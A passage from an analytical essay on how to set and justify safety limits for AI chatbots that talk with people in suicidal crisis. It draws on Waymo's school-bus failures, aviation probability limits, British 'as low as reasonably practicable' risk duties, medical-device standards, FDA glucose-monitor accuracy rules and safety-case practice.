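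Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, is a good test case because its average safety record is excellent and one specific failure is well documented. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than the benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, or about three crashes instead of the 58 expected from the benchmark. They also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists, so there is no sign that Waymo shifted risk onto any of these groups.

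Waymo calculated these figures itself, but an independent study also found fewer crashes than with human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Waymo still has too few miles to compare deaths separately. Waymo also says its crash comparison isn't meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable, a question it addresses in its safety case.

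Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, and in December 2025 the company announced a recall to correct the software. In a statement in Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), Waymo cited its record of far fewer pedestrian injuries but acknowledged that high standards meant recognising when its cars' behaviour should improve. By January 2026 the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 illegal passes, and Education Week (2026) reported that the passes had continued after the recall.

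In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the repair had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

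An illegal pass counts in the crash figures only if the car hits something. A fleet could therefore repeat this dangerous manoeuvre many times without affecting its 95% figure, until it killed a child. Most dangerous answers from a chatbot will likewise injure nobody, so a count of deaths will miss them.

A comparison with human drivers doesn't settle the matter either. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one morning in Austin, when an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan, who wrongly answered that this was not a school bus with active signals, and it drove on. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The Waymo car was no worse than the traffic around it, but passing the bus was still illegal and dangerous, and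 Waymo could correct the cause.

The two sides disagree mainly about what to do until the software is repaired. Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service around schools, and the company refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In Austin, Waymo's cars have 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.25 for human drivers. If a suspension moved a million miles of rides to human drivers, and they crashed at the benchmark rate, there would be about 2.7 more injury crashes. Waymo's refusal may therefore have been the safer choice overall, though children at bus stops would have borne the risk. This calculation would not have justified delaying the repair, because repairing the software doesn't reduce the number of rides.

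Waymo can compare its injuries per mile with police records from the same streets, but chatbot developers don't yet have a benchmark for how many of an assistant's users would have come to harm without it.

Koopman and Widen also describe how the wrong baseline can make a product look safer than it is. Suppose self-driving cars have 10% fewer deaths than ordinary cars only because they all have automatic emergency braking, and the self-driving software makes them slightly more dangerous. Buyers would credit the software with lives that the brakes had saved. Something similar could happen if an assistant's crisis-line button prevented 100 deaths while its conversations contributed to 40. The assistant would save 60 lives compared with no assistant, but 40 fewer than the button alone. So a developer should compare its assistant with a safer version of the same product as well as with no assistant.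 Courts that weigh a design's risks against its usefulness make a similar comparison.

### Ten people saved and one death

Suppose an assistant prevents ten suicides in a year and contributes to the death of one person who would otherwise have lived. The developer can withdraw the assistant, leave it alone, repair the fault without making anyone else worse off, or impose a strict refusal rule that prevents the one death but allows three of the ten suicides.

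| Option | People saved | Deaths it contributes to | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| withdraw it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| leave it alone | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| repair the fault | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| refuse strictly | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Someone who judges by total harm chooses the option with the highest number in the last column. Philosophers call adding up benefits and harms across people *aggregation*. The rival view starts from each person's claim not to bear a risk that others could reasonably have spared them. On that view, the survival of ten strangers does not compensate the person who died, because the benefit goes to other people.

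Both views support repairing the assistant. If a developer knows of a repair and doesn't make it, the ten people saved are no defence even on the first view, because the repaired assistant would save them too. For the same reason, Waymo's average doesn't excuse the school-bus fault. Both views also give reasons not to withdraw the assistant, because the ten people it saves also have a claim to protection.

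The two approaches lead to different choices when the repair is unavailable and the only options are to leave the assistant alone or make it refuse strictly. Counting lives favours leaving it alone, by nine to seven. A defender of individual claims might object that the assistant helps to cause the one death but only fails to prevent the other three. Many people think the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to rescue, as it is for doctors. But giving the first duty absolute priority would rule out vaccines that save thousands of people and very occasionally kill someone. Defenders of vaccines can reply that patients learn of the risk, accept it and benefit themselves, but few chatbot users have had that chance to decide.

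It may be better to consider the risk as it looked to each user beforehand. Suppose that of a million people at risk, 100 would die without the assistant and 91 would die with it. If nobody can tell in advance who will be harmed, each person's risk falls from 100 in a million to 91 in a million. Every user then has a reason to want the assistant, including the one it later fails.

Now suppose that 10,000 of these users have psychosis. Without the assistant five of them would die, and with it six do, while all ten rescues happen in the rest of the group. The total is still 91 deaths, but the risk has risen by a fifth for users with psychosis and fallen by about a tenth for everyone else. Users with psychosis can fairly object that they are being put at greater risk to make other people safer. The net figure of nine lives saved doesn't show this, so a developer relying on it should first check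 whether the assistant raises the risk for any identifiable group.

Total harm is therefore a sensible test of whether to offer an assistant at all, and of whether a safeguard does more harm than good. It is a poor reason to leave a known failure that the developer could reasonably repair, or to accept a risk concentrated on people who get nothing in return. The example also makes deciding whether to offer an assistant look easier than it is, because it assumes that the assistant saves ten people. In reality, the person who died may have left a transcript, but the number saved has to be estimated, and a trial of 210 people is too small for that. A developer that keeps a dangerous behaviour on the grounds that removing it would cause more deaths should have to produce better evidence for that claim.

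## Setting a limit that tightens as severity rises

Even a developer that could prove its assistant saves lives overall would have to decide how often each kind of failure may happen. A single limit can't cover every kind, because one strict enough for answers that endorse a suicide plan would be impossible to meet for answers that are merely a little cold. Regulators of aircraft, industrial plants and medical devices grade failures by severity and allow the worst ones least often. Several of their methods apply to chatbots, though most of their numbers do not.

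### Aviation: one in a billion flight hours

The US rule on the systems of large airliners, 14 CFR 25.1309, grades each failure condition by its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard. An advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration, AC 25.1309-1B (2024), gives the approximate probabilities:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
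|---|---|---|
| major | much heavier crew workload, possibly injuries | one in 100,000 |
| hazardous | serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | one in 10 million |
| catastrophic | multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | one in a billion |

The last figure comes from old accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of those, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, so they allowed each one a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours.

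A chatbot developer can't copy this derivation, because nobody has a comparable accident record for assistants or a list of their failure conditions. Borrowing only the final number doesn't work either, because someone has to choose a unit to replace the flight hour. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million weekly users, who each spend an hour a week on it and together send a billion messages a day, and 1.2 million of those users show signs of suicidal planning each week.

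| Unit of count | Units in a year | Deaths a year at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| a message | 365 billion | 365 |
| an hour of use | 42 billion | 42 |
| a week of use by a person at risk | 62 million | 0.06 |

The strictest reading allows about one death in 16 years, and the loosest allows one a day. The hour is a sensible unit for aircraft, since an airline fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would have one such failure in 20 years for each failure condition, but it doesn't suit a product with 800 million users, most of whom are in no danger.

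Aviation's severity scale doesn't fit chatbots well either. The death of one user resembles a hazardous failure more than a catastrophic one, which would make the limit a hundred times looser. But a fault in a model is present in every conversation with it, so it can kill many people one at a time without causing any single event that looks like a crash.

The rule also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, result in a catastrophic failure. This requirement is more useful because engineers can check it from the design without measuring a rate. For an assistant, they would ask whether one bad answer could reach a person in crisis with nothing else to limit the damage. It could if the model's own training is the only protection. A classifier built from a similar language model may fail in the same conversations. A crisis-line button that is always on screen doesn't depend on any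 model recognising the danger, although the user still has to press it.

### British industrial safety: reducing risk below the limit

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates risks from workplaces such as factories and chemical plants. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) measures risk per person per year. HSE treats a risk of death above one in 1,000 a year as unacceptable for workers. The limit is one in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society. HSE regards a risk below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it *as low as reasonably practicable*.

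Measuring risk per person avoids some of the problems of measuring it per message or per hour, but the result still depends on which people are counted. If the chatbot in the table contributed to 365 deaths a year, the average risk for its 800 million users would be one in 2.2 million, which is broadly acceptable. If all the deaths occurred among the same 1.2 million people at risk, their risk would be about one in 3,300, which is unacceptable. HSE often assesses the risk to a hypothetical person in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as the person most exposed. For a chatbot, that would be someone in crisis who uses it every day, so one in 3,300 is the right figure to use.

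The duty to reduce risk further comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an unsupported underground road fell on him. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The employer may refuse a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the risk and the sacrifice, with the risk insignificant by comparison. A precaution can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than the harm it prevents. HSE has never fixed a ratio, but its guidance mentions factors of about 2 to 10 for risks to the public, with higher factors for higher risks.

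Suppose a safeguard for an assistant costs £12 million a year, and preventing a death is worth £2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require the safeguard if it prevented six deaths a year. With a factor of 3, it becomes compulsory at two deaths a year, and with a factor of 10 at three deaths in five years.

For this calculation, the developer only has to judge whether the safeguard would plausibly prevent two deaths a year. It doesn't need to know how many deaths its assistant contributes to, and it bears the burden of showing that the cost is grossly disproportionate. Its judgment could be badly wrong, since no trial has measured an assistant's effect on suicide. HSE also expects operators to start from established good practice, but developers have little of it. The developer also has to count any deaths the safeguard causes by turning distressed people away, and subtract them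 from the deaths it prevents.

### Medical devices: from hazard to remaining risk

Device makers work through ISO 14971, an international standard for managing risk. It starts from what the product is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it. The maker then follows each danger from its source to a possible injury. The right-hand column applies the steps to a general-purpose assistant:

| Step | Meaning in the standard | Example for an assistant |
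|---|---|---|
| Hazard | a potential source of harm | text that encourages suicide |
| Hazardous situation | circumstances in which someone is exposed to the hazard | a person with suicidal intent reads such text late in a long conversation |
| Harm | injury or damage to health | death |
| Severity | how bad the harm could be | fatal |
| Probability | how likely the harm is | the chance of the situation times the chance that it leads to death |
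| Control | a measure that reduces the risk | a hand-over to a crisis counsellor |
| Remaining risk | the risk left after all controls | someone declines the hand-over and keeps talking |

Guidance on the standard splits the probability of harm into two parts:

*P* = *P*₁ × *P*₂

*P*₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and *P*₂ is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose one in 10,000 people at risk reads an answer that encourages suicide in a given week. Tests and production traffic could support a figure like that for *P*₁, but *P*₂ is unknown. Over the 62 million weeks that people at risk use the chatbot each year, the expected number of deaths is 62 if *P*₂ is one in 100 and 0.06 if it is one in 100,000.

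Under ISO 14971, a maker that can't estimate the probability of a harm must list the possible consequences and use the list to evaluate and control the risk. In effect, how much work the maker must do depends on the severity of the harm. Not knowing *P*₂ therefore doesn't justify leaving the risk out of the file.

The standard also requires the maker to apply controls in order, first trying to make the design inherently safe, then adding protective measures, and only then relying on information such as warnings. For an assistant, a safer design might remove features that encourage all-night conversations, and a protective measure might be a classifier that brings in a human. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes comes last because it leaves the danger in place and depends on a person in crisis to act on it. The maker must also check whether a control creates new risks, as a strict refusal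 rule might.

If the remaining risk is too high and further control isn't practicable, the maker may weigh that risk against the medical benefit. The maker must then judge all the remaining risks together.

Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The standard works as a limit only because a regulator or an auditor can reject those criteria. A chatbot developer could follow every step and pass by choosing lenient criteria. Publishing the criteria before testing would make this easier to notice.

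### Why device software has to assume the failure

Makers of device software also follow IEC 62304, a standard for developing and maintaining it. The 2006 edition, as amended in 2015, has three safety classes. Software is Class A if it can't contribute to an unacceptable risk, Class B if it could contribute to a non-serious injury, and Class C if it could contribute to death or serious injury.

When assigning a class, the maker must assume that the software will fail, with a probability of 1, because engineers have no agreed way of estimating how often it will. Unlike a valve, which wears out at a predictable rate, software fails whenever an input triggers one of its mistakes. The maker may count only controls outside the software as reducing the risk, such as a mechanical stop that limits a pump's dose or a nurse who confirms it.

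An assistant that talks directly to people at home has few controls of that kind, so it would be in Class C whatever its score on a self-harm test. An assistant could be in a lower class if a clinician read its replies before the patient saw them.

Assuming that every model will fail determines how much care the maker must take, but it can't distinguish a good model from a bad one, so the maker still needs tests to choose between them. The Class C requirements also don't suit a language model very well. The standard requires a detailed design and separate verification of each software unit, which is possible for code that people wrote but not for billions of learned numbers.

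Fault injection, a kind of test used by engineers, does carry over. Testers insert an answer endorsing a suicide plan into a simulated conversation and see what the rest of the product does, so they don't have to wait for a rare event. If the other safeguards catch all of 3,000 independent examples, the rule of three gives a miss rate below 0.1% with about 95% confidence. That estimate applies to real failures only if the inserted answers resemble them. Testers will tend to write obvious ones, and the conversations in which a model goes wrong unprompted may also be those that confuse a classifier.

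### The limits for glucose monitors

A continuous glucose monitor is a sensor worn on the body that estimates blood sugar every few minutes. Some send their readings to a pump that doses insulin automatically, so a wrong reading can kill. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these monitors under 21 CFR 862.1355, published in its *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022). The rule is a good model for chatbots because it combines averages with limits on the worst errors.

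The maker must run a clinical study that compares the sensor with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. For adults, the results must clear these floors:

| Sensor reading (mg/dL) | Close to the blood value | Share must exceed | Not far from the blood value | Share must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 70 | within 15 mg/dL | 85% | within 40 mg/dL | 98% |
| 70 to 180 | within 15% | 70% | within 40% | 99% |
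| above 180 | within 15% | 80% | within 40% | 99% |
| whole range | within 20% | 87% | no limit | no limit |

Each percentage applies to the lower one-sided 95% confidence bound, not to the share observed in the study. If readings were independent, a monitor would need about 92 accurate readings out of 100 (92%) to meet the 85% minimum, but only about 870 out of 1,000 (87%). A maker that runs a small study needs a higher share of accurate readings, so it gains nothing from testing too little.

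The floors for separate ranges catch failures that the overall floor can miss. Suppose 5% of readings are below 70 and all of those are wrong, while 92% of the others are accurate. The monitor would be useless to anyone with low blood sugar, but its overall score would be 87.4%, enough to pass the last row in a large study.

Two further limits concern trends. No more than 1% of readings may show glucose rising by over 1 mg/dL a minute when it is actually falling by over 2 mg/dL a minute. The same limit applies to readings that show a fall during an actual rise.

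Finally, the sensor must never show less than 70 when the matching blood value is above 180, or more than 180 when the blood value is below 70. The second error could lead a pump to give insulin to someone whose blood sugar is already dangerously low.

"Never" here applies only to the readings in the study. A monitor that makes this error once in 100,000 readings could still pass, because the error probably wouldn't appear in a study of a few thousand. But a maker can't offset one such error in the study with a thousand excellent readings, as it could under a severity-weighted average.

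The rule also requires the maker to show similar accuracy in children or explain why it doesn't need to. The maker must show that the sensor's data has no clinically significant gaps, and the labelling must describe accuracy in five narrower ranges. A monitor that can't meet the controls falls into Class III, the highest-risk class, which requires premarket approval.

### A similar rule for an assistant

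An assistant's answers can't be checked against a laboratory value, so clinicians would have to supply the reference. They would assign each simulated person a level of risk before the test and sort bad answers into severity classes. The glucose rule groups results by the sensor's reading, but grouping conversations by what the assistant detects would leave out everyone whose distress it missed. Each long conversation with a distinct simulated person would count as one result. The percentages below are illustrative and have no clinical basis yet.

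| In the glucose rule | In a rule for assistants |
|---|---|
| floors for close accuracy | every answer is acceptable in more than 85% of conversations with people at high risk, and in more than 80% at medium or low risk |
| floors against large errors | no serious failure, such as discouraging someone from seeking help, in more than 99% of conversations at each level of risk |
| limits on wrong trends | when a person's danger rises, the assistant becomes more reassuring in at most 1% of conversations |
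| readings that must never occur | no answer endorses a suicide plan, helps someone with stated intent to carry one out, or tells a person with signs of a medical emergency to stay at home |
| no significant gaps in data | more than 90% of harmless questions about suicide and health get a useful answer |
| separate evidence for children | the same limits apply to a separate set of teenage profiles |

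As in the glucose rule, the lower 95% confidence bounds would have to meet the percentages set for accuracy, serious failures and useful answers. With 3,000 people at each level of risk, an assistant could make a serious error in up to 20 conversations per level and still meet the 99% minimum, but it would fail if it gave a single potentially fatal answer.

The standard requires a minimum rate of useful answers because an assistant that refused every sensitive question would otherwise pass easily. Ash, the mental health chatbot that directly answered only 5% of the safest questions about suicide, might fail to meet that minimum, depending on whether clinicians counted its indirect answers as useful.

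A condition that something must never happen encourages developers to test less unless the rule also fixes the size of the test. An assistant that gives a potentially fatal answer in one conversation in 100,000 has a 3% chance of failing a test of 3,000 conversations and a 95% chance of failing one of 300,000. Retests also make it easier for an unsafe assistant to pass. One that fails once in 1,000 conversations has about a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-conversation test, but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. The rule should therefore require developers to use a fixed number of new profiles for every attempt and to publish all attempts.

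A chatbot could pass and still do a lot of harm, because a test of 3,000 people with no failures only supports a failure rate below 0.1%. So the test can only be one part of the limit. The aviation requirement would add that no single bad answer may be enough to cause a death, and the British duty would require the developer to keep reducing the risk after the chatbot passes.

### Whether a chatbot is a medical device

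The FDA could set limits like these only for medical devices. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health-law centre at Harvard, stresses that products meeting this definition fall under FDA jurisdiction and that manufacturers are responsible for complying.

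Developers sell general-purpose assistants for writing, coding and answering questions. A million people a week discuss suicide with ChatGPT, but a product's intended use depends mainly on how its maker designs and presents it. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's purview. A small company that says its chatbot treats depression is therefore subject to device regulation, while a far larger company whose assistant has the same conversations mostly isn't.

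In November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI devices for mental health. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair began by excluding broadly available AI tools from the discussion. FDA staff recommended applying ISO 14971 throughout a device's life and named missed crises, misread symptoms and inadequate therapeutic content as potential hazards.

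The committee considered a series of hypothetical products and wanted more evidence as the danger grew. This amounts to a limit that tightens with severity, though the committee attached no numbers to it. For a prescription chatbot that treats adults with major depression, it asked for trials with better comparisons than a waiting list and for data on how often the device misses safety events. It would consider an over-the-counter version only for mild cases with an existing diagnosis. Members thought current AI systems could not reliably detect suicidality or judge severity in people without a diagnosis, and they saw the greatest risk in a product that diagnoses and treats several conditions on its own. They also wanted much stricter requirements for products used by anyone aged 21 or under.

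Some speakers at the public hearing disputed the line between devices and wellness products. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, argued that the categories overlap and that vulnerable users can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, said that wellness chatbots could remain low-risk under existing guidance. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, objected that device status would burden simple tools that help people in need. That burden is real, but Zuckerman's point is hard to answer because a product's label stays fixed even when a user's condition changes during a conversation.

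FDA has moved slowly since then. It updated its policy on wellness products in January 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* notes that the new guidance does not specifically address AI products. In August, FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. FDA's page on the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change.

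The paper places each function on a grid. One axis runs from giving neutral information, through directing someone to act, to acting without supervision. The other is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, gives some of FDA's examples. FDA ranks advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy low and advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain high. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make advice less directive. FDA would also judge whole conversations, since a chat that begins with information can drift into directing someone's actions. It would count needless emergency referrals as harm.

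Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to ISO 14971, with the software's independence standing in for the probability of harm. The match is rough, because independence affects whether anyone will catch a wrong answer but not how often the software gives one. Lenz also observes that FDA has not discussed how makers should arrive at the design requirements on which acceptance criteria depend. The law firm Covington adds in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that FDA has not set the level of scrutiny for each part of the grid or settled which functions are devices.

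*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA took comments until 19 October 2026 and received hundreds. One came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks the FDA to leave out software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. Covington expects formal policy could take months or years.

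A limit could arrive sooner through a single product. The glucose rule began when one company, Dexcom, asked FDA in December 2017 to classify its new monitor. FDA agreed the following March and attached the accuracy limits, which later makers of the same type of device had to meet. FDA could likewise set limits for later chatbots when it authorises the first one to treat depression. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. Innolitics disagrees, citing an UpDoc product that FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes that product as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol, which may explain the disagreement.

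The European Union and the United Kingdom similarly use intended purpose to decide whether software is a medical device. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, and its recitals exclude general-purpose software even when people use it in healthcare. The regulation classifies software devices by the severity of possible harm, and those that inform diagnosis or treatment are in Class III if the resulting decisions could cause death. Makers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, so cost is a weaker reason for leaving a risk in place than under the British test. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it sets no permitted rate of harmful answers. In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory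 Agency's 2025 guidance on digital mental health products also considers how much the software does.

### Objections to a numerical limit

Nobody agrees on the unit of exposure, and the choice of unit changed the permitted deaths by a factor of nearly 6,000. But a limit doesn't have to be arbitrary because its unit is set by convention. Regulators settled on the flight hour that way, because it roughly tracks the danger to the people aboard. For suicide, a week of use by a person at risk tracks the danger far better than a message does. Identifying those people is still difficult, but a regulator could reduce the problem by specifying which detector to use and requiring a second count over all users.

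Without a known failure rate, a developer can't show that its product meets a ceiling of one death in a billion hours, so a regulator that imposed one would get either no products or unsupported claims. The other methods don't need the rate. IEC 62304 assumes the failure will happen, the British duty depends on what more the developer could do, and the glucose rule sets minimums that a study of realistic size can test.

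Open-ended use is harder to deal with because people can say anything to an assistant, whereas the glucose monitor measures one quantity. FDA acknowledges in its discussion paper that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large to test, MedTech Dive reports. It proposes examining devices somewhat as the medical profession examines doctors, without testing them on every case they might meet. The comparison is limited because a model's blind spot affects everyone who uses it, not just one doctor's patients. A better approach is to start from the gravest harms, which are few even though the inputs are unlimited. A developer can work backwards from death by suicide, violence or an untreated emergency to the answers that could contribute to it. The developer will still miss some routes, such as the private code for self-harm that one user of Ash had, so a limit based on known dangers also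 needs evidence from real use.

A fixed error limit need not demand perfection, which Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, who presented the Therabot trial, warned against expecting at the advisory committee meeting. The glucose rule tolerates a large error in up to 1% or 2% of readings and completely prohibits only two kinds of mistake. Others doubt that a fixed limit is fair when human clinicians don't face one, a question Digital Health Insights raises about FDA's proposals. But most clinicians would accept that a colleague who endorsed a patient's suicide plan had failed, however low that colleague's average error rate was.

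The last worry is that companies would treat a limit as permission to cause any harm that falls within it. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen told the committee that companies may use FDA's authorisation as a shield, which would make it harder for people they harm to seek recourse. A developer that met a limit of 0.1% could similarly treat harm to everyone within that 0.1% as approved. The British system addresses this by imposing a duty to reduce risk even when the limit is met. An operator whose risk is well inside the tolerable band must still adopt any precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate, so a developer that knew of an inexpensive fix for a fatal failure would have to make it, however good its test results were.

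## Writing the safety case

A safety case explains in writing why a developer's test results and safety measures together give a person in crisis enough protection, and what risks remain, so that other people can challenge the reasoning. A developer needs this explanation even after meeting a numerical limit, because a test on 3,000 simulated people that found no failures, a classifier's miss rate, a crisis-line button and a plan for repairs don't by themselves show that the protection is enough.

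### Where safety cases came from

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The better-known origin is the Piper Alpha disaster of July 1988, when explosions and fire on a North Sea oil platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator show how it controls its major hazards, and regulations in 1992 made offshore safety cases compulsory.

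Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea platforms for the Health and Safety Executive in the decade after the fire, argues in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that rule-writers could never have kept up with the technology and that platforms differ too much for one rulebook. Cullen therefore kept some fixed rules but required the operator to argue for its own design and a regulator to challenge that argument. The same reasoning applies to chatbots, which also change quickly and differ from one another.

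Habli, Hawkins and Alexander write in *Safety Cases* (2021) that new defence, nuclear and rail systems in Britain need a safety case before approval.

### The parts of a safety case

A *claim* is a statement about the system that can be true or false, such as "the assistant notices when a user is planning suicide". The *context* specifies which version, users and conditions the claim covers. The *evidence* might be that, in tests with 100 simulated users who were planning suicide, the assistant noticed 98 of the plans. The *argument* explains why that evidence is good enough. In this example, it has to explain why the simulated users resemble real ones and why missing two in 100 is tolerable.

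People writing safety cases often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI template for putting test evidence directly under a claim that a system posed no risk of new cyberattacks, with no reasoning in between.

Engineers use the term *defeater* for a doubt that could invalidate the argument. For example, if all 100 simulated users announced their plans openly, the 98% figure would be accurate but the claim could still be false. A good safety case lists its defeaters and explains what the developer did about each.

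### Infusion pumps and NHS software

An infusion pump delivers drugs or fluids into a patient at a controlled rate. After many recalls and injuries, the FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) recommended that makers submit a safety assurance case with their application to sell a pump. The recommendation isn't binding, so makers may use another approach that satisfies the law.

The case starts with a claim about the whole pump, for stated users and conditions. Under that claim, it lists each hazard and its causes, with evidence that the finished device controls them. The FDA asks for a separate argument, called a confidence case, that the maker's search for hazards was complete. Makers have to justify their pass marks and consider *common cause failures*, in which one event disables several protections. FDA reviewers later use data from pumps on sale to check whether the argument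 holds.

The FDA's examples of causes include human behavior, such as a patient muffling the pump's speaker or ignoring a warning because it appears so often. Users could likewise learn to ignore a helpline number if an assistant gives it in response to every sad remark.

England's National Health Service goes further and requires makers of health software to produce a clinical safety case under the standard DCB0129. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) gives the standard's legal basis as section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012. The standard was still active in August 2026, and NHS England was consulting on how to improve it. NHS buyers routinely check compliance, according to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, and a companion standard covers the organisations that put the software into use.

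The maker appoints a Clinical Safety Officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management, who must approve the safety case report. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* says this officer may run hazard workshops and judge whether the evidence shows that the maker has reduced or accepted each risk. The hazard log lists each hazard with its causes, its possible effect on a patient, the controls, the evidence for them, and the risk before and after they are applied. The maker must revisit the safety case when it changes the software or when reports from use cast doubt on the argument.

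For an assistant, a new model would trigger a revision of the safety case, and a change to the standing instructions or a new memory feature should too. But DCB0129 applies to software for health and care services in England, so it doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot on someone's own phone. The officer's signature also isn't an independent review, since the company chooses the officer. Still, the officer is named and could lose their professional registration, which gives them a reason to refuse to sign.

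### A skeleton for an assistant

A developer could write the top claim like this: "For users in suicidal crisis, we have identified the ways in which a conversation with this version of our app could contribute to death or lasting injury, and have made the risk as low as reasonably practicable." Haddon-Cave (2017) recommends this kind of wording in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. He endorses two York engineers' advice that a case should argue that the risks are controlled, because no system is absolutely safe.

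In the context, the developer would list the languages and age groups it tested and state whether the claim covers only its own app. The claim would have to be limited to that app if the case relied on the app's standing instructions, as Anthropic's fixes for self-harm regressions did.

Five sub-claims could support the top claim:

| Sub-claim | Evidence that would count | What would defeat it | Place of an aggregate rate |
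|---|---|---|---|
| **Recognition:** the assistant notices a crisis, even an indirect one | miss rates for each level of risk and style of disclosure; clinicians' reading of random unflagged conversations | a group of people, or a way of speaking, that it regularly misses | useful if counted over people in crisis |
| **Response:** its answers stay safe in long conversations | complete simulated and real conversations, graded by their worst answer | a reproducible conversation in which it endorses a plan | useful for comparing versions, but cannot offset a potentially fatal answer |
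| **Independent safeguards:** another layer catches what the model mishandles | the second layer's miss rate on the first layer's actual failures | one cause that disables both layers | a rate for each layer is not enough without the joint rate |
| **Escalation:** people who need human help can reach it | the share of people offered a connection who get through, and how long they wait | a closed or overloaded service; users who hide their distress to avoid the police | the share of answers containing a helpline number is weak evidence |
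| **Correction:** the developer finds and repairs grave failures after release | dated records of serious reports, repairs and retests | a known failure that returns after a repair | can reveal a general decline, but not whether one fault is gone |

Each average in the table is evidence for one sub-claim, and none supports the top claim directly. A developer that cites "our model gives acceptable answers 97% of the time" as direct evidence for the top claim has left out the argument linking the two.

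The choice of denominator is especially important for recognition. If 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, a detector that never flags anything classifies 99.95% of messages correctly, but its error rate among people in crisis is 100%.

*SAFE-Teen* (2026) shows what better evidence might look like. Its rubric of 22 criteria separates suicidal thoughts from intent, preparation, an attempt, and self-injury without suicidal intent. The researchers also build matched versions of each conversation that differ only in one thing the simulated teenager does, such as disclosing a risk or responding to an offer of help. If the chatbot's answers are the same with and without the disclosure, it probably failed to detect the risk.

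A chatbot that classifies someone's risk correctly at the start of a chat can still miss a later crisis, because people can move towards crisis and back within a single conversation, as Saltz and Leibowicz point out. Past attempts and self-injury are the best predictors of suicide, but most AI systems have no access to that history. The safety case should therefore include simulated people whose risk rises late in the conversation, and others who never mention an earlier attempt.

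To test the sub-claim about responses, testers need to continue the conversation after the assistant recommends help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examines this stage, where many tests would stop. Its coding scheme records, for example, whether the chatbot encourages safety planning after the user says no, and whether it describes itself as being "here" or not going anywhere. Those words might comfort someone, but they could also make a lonely person more dependent on the chatbot, so the safety case would need evidence about their effects over many turns.

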